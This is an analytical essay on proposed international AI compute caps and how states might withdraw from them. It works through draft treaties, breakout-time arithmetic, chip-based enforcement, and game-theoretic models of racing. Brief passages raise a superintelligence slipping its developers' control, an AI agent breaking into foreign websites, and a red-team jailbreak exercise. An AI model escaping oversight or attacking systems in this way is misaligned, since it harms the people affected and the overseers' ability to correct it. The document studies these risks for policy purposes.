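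Katzke and Futerman's claim that a superintelligence project would be separate from the economy is weaker. The systems that lead up to superintelligence are already widely used, and Fujimoto and Benz describe several partnerships between AI companies and arms makers. Each new use gives governments another reason to refuse inspections. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to detect.

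AI software as a whole belongs with cyber weapons and drones in the hardest group. For now, the largest training runs are more like nuclear technology, because their purpose is hard to see but they need rare equipment in a few places that inspectors can visit.

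## How do proposed AI agreements deal with a member that wants to leave?

By early December 2026, the major powers had not agreed on an international limit on AI compute or capabilities, so no government had faced the choice of leaving one. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would require a departing state to help the others confirm that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. In July 2026, Finke proposed an agreement that would run for only five years at first and that a member could leave on four months' notice.

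### What governments have agreed so far

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own account, and the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said an incident might be an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. For the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026),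 a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the Chinese account, Xi says only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). With no agreed text, each government can decide for itself which operations are "major"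 and how involved the human has to be.

Six technology companies also signed an accord with the American government at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could stop observing it without giving notice.

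None of these arrangements limits compute or capabilities. The military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, and Bessent said it would not affect the race to build better systems. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Arrangements this loose can end without any member leaving. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society treats that understanding as still in effect, perhaps because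 it needs no staff or meetings.

### The cap in the 2025 draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody can show that it is safe. Their draft makes leaving so difficult because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the cap of 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had openly released many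 of them, so nobody could recall them all.

To enforce the cap, members would have 120 days to move all their larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities, or declare the facilities that already held them. They would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help show whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

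An owner could keep 16 H100s outside this system. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but two years to reach 10^24. A cheat with an undeclared group of that size could therefore do some unapproved training, but would struggle to exceed the cap.

Inspectors could also visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only if every member of the Executive Council agreed, so the United States and China could each block such a visit to its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both governments use their intelligence services to check on each other, and by giving them all the information the technical body collects.

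Some trade rules are designed for the possibility that a member leaves. Members could normally sell one another AI chips, which last only a few years. The whole Executive Council would have to consent to a sale of chipmaking equipment, and it would consider how likely the buyer was to withdraw. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help, and then leave. The council could also limit how many chips members make each year, so that none could stockpile them for use after withdrawing.

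### Could a member really leave?

Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration and lets a member withdraw on 12 months' notice. The departing member must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI systems after it leaves.

Article XII provides for "protective actions" against dangerous AI development. Members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could disrupt the work or disable the chips, presumably by sabotage or force if necessary. Keeping the chips in a few known places would make this easier.

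Both members and outsiders would face such actions. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. A state that completed its withdrawal would become an outsider and have to give up the chips it was allowed as a member.

Withdrawal normally releases a state from a treaty's obligations, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under this draft, a state could leave the organisation and would give up its part in running the agreement, but it would still be subject to the limit.

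Scher and colleagues would probably accept that description. They compare the creation of even one superintelligence by an outsider to a large-scale nuclear war, and if they are right, a state can still endanger others after it leaves. Certification also helps the remaining members tell harmless leavers from dangerous ones. A government that resents the burden, or suspects the inspectors of spying, can leave and show that it is not a threat. If a government refuses to cooperate, the others have up to a year to respond.

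Leaving would do serious harm even to a member that posed no threat, because it would lose the data centres that run its ordinary AI services. The draft doesn't forbid it from renting computing power in the remaining members' data centres, but it would then depend on the governments whose agreement it had just left.

The United States and China would have some reason to sign such a treaty, since each would get a veto over most decisions and would know that its main rival faced the same cap. But Scher and colleagues admit that powerful states would join only if they thought it served their interests, and that the political will doesn't yet exist. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban treaty, even though its withdrawal terms are milder than these.

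The terms would also bind members unequally. Other members could probably disable a small country's data centres, but they could not attack American or Chinese ones without risking a nuclear war. A great power might therefore sign because it doubted that anyone could enforce Article XII against it. Its rival would doubt this too, and so would have good reason to distrust the agreement.

### A five-year agreement with an easier exit

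Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign a compute cap, and that none of them can remotely switch off another's chips. A government that broke the agreement would then mainly lose its reputation. A strict exit rule might therefore backfire, because a government that felt trapped could violate the cap.

Finke's agreement would last five years. An organisation set up at the start would use that time to propose relaxation conditions, which are tests that must be met before members raise the cap. The conditions would then need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw at any point because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

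Finke chooses the notice period by imagining that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members should be free to respond before it catches up. Finke assumes that the cap is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run today. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but developers have completed one leading facility in around four. With a 12-month notice period, a member might still be bound by the cap for eight months after the outsider's data centre opened, whereas a four-month period would free the member by the time the data centre opened.

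The result depends on the size of the cap. Under the much lower cap that Scher and colleagues propose, a thousand H100s at the speed assumed above could complete the largest permitted training run in about 12 days. An outsider could probably fit that many chips into an existing building, so by Finke's reasoning the notice period should be only a few weeks. Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster, and that members might need less protection if they could monitor or prevent an outsider's purchases.

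The derivation also covers the danger from outsiders but not from the member that withdraws. Four months' notice protects the departing member better than those that stay. If the United States gave notice, the others would want as much time as possible to prepare, since American companies would already have the data centres.

If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether, citing the relative success of the Washington naval treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the NPT. But the naval treaty did allow members to leave from the end of 1936, and Japan left as soon as it could. That precedent supports a fixed period in which nobody may leave, such as Finke's five years, but it is little evidence of what would happen if members could never leave.

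Even without the clause, a member might still be able to leave, because the law of treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks one likely change of this kind would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators who had discussed that possibility and then left out the clause would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't foreseen it.

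| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| **Notice of withdrawal** | 12 months | 4 months |
| **What the leaver must do** | Help certify that it can't build dangerous AI | Point to extraordinary events |
| **Who can raise the cap** | The technical body, unless the United States or China objects | The members, once they have agreed on conditions and met them |
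| **If members can't agree to change the cap** | The cap stays | They can extend the agreement briefly or end it |

AI companies have already made their restraint depend on whether a rival might catch up. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Such a condition is defensible, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But if two companies are level and both have this policy, neither will pause, even if both would gladly stop together. In that case, a promise to pause if the rival does too would work better, provided each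 could check on the other. Anthropic also judges its own lead, whereas members of the 1936 naval treaty had to tell their partners how far they would exceed the limits and why.

### Relaxing a limit and departing from it

Members who lawfully relax a limit change it for everyone, through a procedure they accepted beforehand, whereas a member that departs frees only itself. Either could lead to the same training run. If the members raise the cap to 10^25 FLOP because safety research has met their conditions, an American company that then trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has kept the agreement. If the company trains the same model a year earlier, with only its government's permission, the United States has departed from the agreement.

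None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies which achievements would end it. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has done its work. An AI agreement also needs a procedure for raising its cap, because most of its supporters want the benefits of advanced AI eventually. Without one, a government that thinks the danger has passed can act on that belief only by leaving.

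Good conditions for relaxing the limits are hard to write. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a years-long record of solved safety problems and expert consensus that the methods work. Finke considers it more important that a condition track the real danger than that members can easily verify it, and notes that these two goals often conflict. For example, members could fairly easily count the harm done by existing AI systems. But a few years without incidents under the cap would not prove that much larger models were safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

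Safety tests have a similar weakness. Finke describes how paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten test questions. Nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government could have cited the first result to argue for raising the cap, or the second to argue for keeping it.

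For this reason, Finke would let the new organisation study the problem before proposing conditions for raising the cap. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before they agreed on limits. Unlike the convention, Finke's proposal would put the cap in force from the start and leave only those conditions until later.

The rules for handling disagreement may matter more than the conditions themselves. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cap would stay in place if either the United States or China objected to an increase. A government that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade its rival or leave. Under Finke's proposal, a member that wanted to leave could reject every set of conditions for five years and then refuse an extension. The agreement would then end lawfully for everyone, without that member having to give notice or explain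 itself. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity seemed too unlikely, which would make this tactic harder.

Members can also come close to leaving by having the limits lawfully relaxed. In the 2025 draft, ordinary members have no veto over the cap. If the United States and China both wanted to train larger models, they could let the technical body raise the cap, and the smaller members, having given up their own projects, could only protest or leave. The technical body may also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that its director considers safe. CoCom's history suggests that members would ask for more and more exceptions.

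### Capping compute or limiting capabilities

A compute cap is a proxy for what its supporters care about, an AI's capabilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time tests revealed a dangerous ability, the model would already exist, and inspectors would have to control its use and prevent anyone from copying it. But developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use, so inspectors can stop a run that would exceed the cap before it starts.

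Compute is also easier to measure. The draft counts operations in two ways, as a raw total and as the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, and uses the higher figure. A developer therefore can't halve its official total by switching to 8-bit numbers. Governments would still argue about what belongs in the total. The draft defines training as computation that adjusts a model's internal parameters, so a government might claim that generating training data with an older model doesn't count.

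The cap's main weakness is that better algorithms could let members train much more capable models without breaking it. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued for the five years of Finke's agreement, the compute needed would fall 243-fold (3^5), and a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. To hold capabilities steady, members would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft requires approval.

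To prevent this, the draft restricts research on more efficient training and allows only approved methods in monitored runs. But inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a few people working on an algorithm. Finke, by contrast, expects AI to keep improving under the cap.

A capability limit would not go out of date in this way. Finke suggests that members could prohibit systems able to copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level or do a large share of today's intellectual work. If such a limit captured the danger accurately, members would not need conditions for relaxing it, because any model that stayed below it would be acceptable however much compute it used. Finke concedes that nobody has yet specified capability levels that would still work if a developer tried to get around them.

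A capability limit would be much easier to reinterpret than a numerical limit such as 10^24, which 3 × 10^24 clearly exceeds. A government could argue that its model needed occasional human help and therefore did not copy itself independently, or that the testers had given it unrealistic advantages. Outsiders who couldn't run the model would struggle to prove otherwise.

States can get around a precise numerical limit if the wording attached to it is loose. The missile regime had exact thresholds, but the United States still reinterpreted the "strong presumption" attached to them. The loosest wording in the 2025 draft allows exceptions for activities "deemed safe", and a government that wanted to exceed the cap without leaving would probably try to use those exceptions first.

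Scher and colleagues give capabilities a smaller role than the count of operations. The technical body could examine a model during a permitted run and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. This would catch some dangers that the count misses. But because the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, either could overrule a pause on one of its own companies.

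## What would a powerful state gain by leaving an AI limit first?

A government that leaves a compute cap still has to train a better AI, and meanwhile the other parties can start training their own or try to stop it. Its gain depends mostly on how long training takes and how soon the others react. It also has to decide whether winning an AI race would be worth the danger of taking part.

### Breakout time

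For a state leaving an AI limit, breakout time is the time it needs to train a system the limit prohibits. The state needs chips it can use freely, a site with enough electricity to run them, and time for the training run.

Suppose the state has 100,000 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, the figure that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses for an H100, and the state gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days.

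The speed of the chips is well known, but the 40% is an assumption. At 50%, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, 100,000 chips would finish in 23 days. The 10^26 is an illustration, set at a hundred times their proposed cap, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. If it took 10^27, even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months at 40%.

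The state can start almost immediately if its chips are already in a working data centre, but if the agreement has scattered them among small sites, it must first bring them together and supply the power. If it also had to build a data centre, and did so in four months as in Finke's fastest example, its breakout time with 100,000 chips would rise from one month to about five. Real breakout times would probably be longer, because the calculation leaves out failed runs and the experiments that developers do beforehand.

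Members can lengthen breakout time by dismantling chips. If they dismantled nine in ten, the state with 100,000 would have 10,000 left and need 290 days. Scher and colleagues think that if members also dismantled the factories and the rest of the supply chain, a state might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They don't propose this, because they want people to keep using existing AI. But they admit that leaving the chips in place might give the others too little time to stop a state that openly broke the agreement.

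Joint control could have the same effect without destroying any chips. If 90,000 of the state's chips sat in another member's territory, or ran only with that member's permission, the state would again have to start with 10,000 if it left. But the host might itself leave and seize the chips.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests designing a pause around breakout time, as the negotiators with Iran did. Members would choose a target of two to three years, then adjust how many chips anyone may hold and how capable the permitted models may be. If the permitted models are less capable, a departing state has further to go, so members could allow more chips for the same breakout time. They might even delete the strongest existing models, though a departing state could still start from the best models already free to download. The target is long because the estimates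 are very uncertain. If members aim for three years and are badly wrong, they may still have one year, but if they aim for one year, they may have only four months.

According to the post, AI differs from uranium because each advance speeds up the next. This slightly overstates the difference, because Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60% had also made the last step to weapons grade much quicker. In both cases, a limit set just below the dangerous level gives little warning.

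### What happens to algorithms under the cap

Breakout time also shrinks during the agreement as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

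The table applies these rates to the state with 10,000 chips and a system that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start of the agreement. The slowest rate is invented, to show what might happen if the cap slowed research.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Breakout time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 289 days | 193 days | 129 days |
| 3-fold | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
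| 60-fold | 289 days | 5 days | 2 hours |

Nobody could really organise such a project in two hours, but at that rate the number of chips would soon stop mattering. After three years, a single H100 could do the training in about two weeks. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

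The estimates differ partly because there is no single natural way to measure progress. Researchers can track how much less compute a given ability needs, or how much more capable models become with the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at both. An average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the usual rate, that reduction would take nearly two years.

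*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend heavily on scale. Developers who kept training larger models became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers gained far less. If most improvements work only at large scale, limits on compute could substantially slow this progress, and the fast rates in the table would be too pessimistic.

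*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* offers less hope. It estimates how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps. It concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically, although caps 10 to 100 times below the compute used for leading models in 2025 might have some effect.

Both findings could be right if researchers can discover a method with little compute but need a large training run to get its full benefit. Models trained under the cap would then improve slowly, and members might conclude that breakout times were still long. A state that left could apply several years of accumulated methods in its first large run. Automated research could make the problem worse, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that AI systems may take over this kind of work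 relatively early.

### The leaver's head start

A long breakout time does not by itself reduce the leaver's lead. Suppose two members have the same chips and one secretly starts a forbidden run. The other takes 10 days to notice and another 20 to decide to follow, so it will finish 30 days behind whether the run takes 29 days or 290.

Breakout time does determine what else the rival can do. If each state has 100,000 chips, the leaver finishes just before its rival begins. If each has 10,000, the rival still has about 260 days to negotiate, impose sanctions or disrupt the project, and it can train its own model at the same time. If the leaver gives notice and honours the notice period, the rival can also prepare before any forbidden run starts, and most of the head start disappears.

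A 30-day lead may not be worth much. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that lead has not given the United States anything close to the power to disarm China. But this is reassuring only while progress stays fairly steady. If AI systems begin to do most of the research on their successors, a month could matter much more.

The time available to respond may also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep building data centres. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level in secret. That exceeds its six-month lag because it learns much of what it knows from the leader, and there is less to learn once the leader stops improving its AI. By month 24, the follower would have much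 more compute and need only 5.7 months.

Inspectors therefore have to detect a secret project sooner, and inspections become more expensive. In Gan's example, inspections stop being worth their cost at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. A five-year pause like the one proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would run past all of these dates.

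The dates depend on illustrative inputs, including compute that doubles every six months and assumed national payoffs, so month 19 is too uncertain to plan around. The mechanism is more persuasive than the numbers. It also implies that an annual limit on members' chip production, which the 2025 draft treaty allows, would slow the change.

### Restrictions built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposal to attach a small secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to other governments what the chip had been doing, or it could stop the chip from running prohibited work. Both uses would help enforce a limit, but they would affect a state's departure from it quite differently.

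If the processors only report, every member keeps chips that can run forbidden training. Each knows that the others will drop the limit as soon as they detect a violation. The restrictions then end for everyone at about the same time, so the first to leave gains only a head start that lasts until the others notice and react, which is 30 days in the example above.

If the chips enforce the rules, no government can leave by announcing it, because changing the rules takes the approval of all or most of the members. But a government that secretly found a way around the restrictions would have a much bigger advantage, since its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If the rivals needed another 150 days to remove the restrictions from their own chips, the lead would grow from 30 days to 180. With 100,000 chips, the government that left could complete six runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. If the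 rules also needed regular renewal, it might shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie therefore think the reporting version would probably be more stable, even though the enforcing version sounds stricter. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours outside the limit could win a decisive advantage, since reporting would then come too late, but they don't find that plausible at present. The drawback of the reporting version is that when it fails, it fails all at once, and every member has a large stock of unrestricted chips to race with.

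They also suggest spreading the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. This would preserve a dependence that several governments are spending heavily to escape.

### The argument that leaving first defeats itself

In the cases so far, the state that leaves gains something by getting ahead. Katzke and Futerman argue that in the case that matters most, a race to superintelligence, getting ahead would endanger the leader too. They work out what follows from what supporters of a race already believe, without trying to show that superintelligence is coming.

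Supporters believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. That state's capabilities would have to pull ahead very quickly, because other countries would keep up if progress were gradual. Supporters also believe that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival, since otherwise there would be no rival to race against.

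If both beliefs are true, a rival that sees the project under way must treat it as a threat to its existence. It may attack the data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the racing state might escape this danger. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the second belief. The project might stay secret, but it would be far too large to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, in which case the two are so close that neither can slow down for safety without risking defeat. Spying by the rival doesn't help the racing state, because the rival keeps pace if it can steal the work and has more reason to attack if it can't.

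If the state finishes anyway, it will have a system able to defeat the armies of great powers, which could also defeat the state itself if it lost control. The rapid leap that makes the advantage decisive also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. If the state does keep control, the few people in charge hold the same overwhelming power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman point out that an American project could end democracy even though it was justified as a defence of it.

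If these dangers are great enough, each government would rather that nobody built superintelligence, and it would race only if it expected the other to. This is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should also hold back if 10*p* is at least 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be at least 1/2. Inspections can therefore be far from perfect if both sides fear the race enough.

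The argument is strong against a government that holds both beliefs, but much weaker against one that expects leaving to bring a large but not decisive advantage. Such a government might want to train past the cap for better software, faster research and somewhat better weapons. Rivals would have less reason to go to war over that, and the government would have less reason to fear its own system. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

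They also give an example of a state that cares only about survival and is deciding whether to build the system. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that its rival will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of the rival building superintelligence to 5%, the state would hold back, even though its own risk of losing control would still be 10%.

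### The argument that leaving always pays

Dasdan argues the opposite, that a state or company does better by advancing whatever the others do. If the others hold back, it captures the market and the military lead, and if they push ahead, it must do the same or fall behind. Economic and military gains also come from the same work, so even if governments settled their military rivalry, commercial competition would still push them to advance. This argument covers the moderate advantages that Katzke and Futerman's leaves out.

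As evidence, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite years of talks about limits on weapons. But no agreement limited those drones, and the two countries were already fighting. The case shows how fast rivals copy a useful weapon in wartime, but it does not show that they would abandon a working limit in peacetime.

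Dasdan's argument also contains a tension. Dasdan says that a race would not be worth the risk even for the winner, because a catastrophe would harm the winner too and the lead might not last. If so, a government that fully accounted for the danger would not start a race against rivals who were holding back. Leaving is the better choice whatever the others do only if governments give the danger less weight than Dasdan thinks it deserves. Dasdan expects them to, because falling behind looks certain and immediate while a catastrophe looks distant. That may well be right, but it would mean the race results from governments' beliefs, which can change.

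### How perceived risk changes the answer

Aarne and Petrie's model shows where the two arguments differ. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth *V*, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *r*, and if it doesn't, the first state to leave wins with probability *q*. Leaving first is therefore worth *V* × (1 − *r*) × *q*, and a state gains by leaving first if this is more than 1.

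In their main example, *V* is 1.5 and *r* is 10%, so a state gains by leaving only if *q* is above 74%. They think quick detection could keep *q* well below that. The table uses less favourable numbers, with *V* at 2 and *q* at 70%. If both states race from the start, each has an even chance of winning.

| Perceived risk of catastrophe | Both keep the limit | Leave first | Rival leaves first | Both race from the start |
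|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At 5%, each state does best by leaving first, although both would prefer the agreement to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Dasdan would expect. The incentive to leave first disappears at about 29%, so at 30% or 50% neither state wants to leave unless it fears that the other will. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

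Nobody has measured any of these inputs. Engineers can measure a chip's speed, there are records of how long data centres took to build, and estimates of algorithmic progress use real data, even though they differ twentyfold. There is no such data on the value of winning an AI race or the first leaver's chance of winning it. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are opinions, since no such catastrophe has happened. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because they expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous than AI development in general.

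Counting defeat and catastrophe as equally bad also favours restraint, but Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, leaving first at a perceived risk of 30% would be worth 0.7 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.04, and the state would leave after all.

Suppose one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%. Both prefer the limit to an immediate race, the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.50, so both may sign the same text in good faith. Once they have signed, the first government could gain 0.33 by leaving before the other, while the second would lose 0.30 by doing the same, and no one could tell this from their signatures.

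The frightened government may still be the one that leaves. It gets 0.30 if it stays and its rival leaves first, and 0.70 if it leaves first itself. It should leave once it thinks the chance of its rival leaving first is above 43%. Like the small suppliers that stopped holding back when they doubted their partners, it would be acting on a suspicion that could be wrong.

Faster detection would make leaving less attractive to both governments. If it cut the first leaver's chance of winning from 70% to 52%, leaving would be worth 0.99 to the less worried government and staying would be worth 1, so it would have no reason to leave. The other members could also make staying worth more than 1 by offering it concessions, such as a larger share of the permitted compute.

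Safety research could prolong cooperation or encourage a state to leave. In Gan's model, safety research that both countries match and verify extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because it makes the agreement more valuable. But if the research convinces a government that the risk has fallen from 50% to 5%, the value of leaving first rises from 0.70 to 1.33, and that government would do better to leave.
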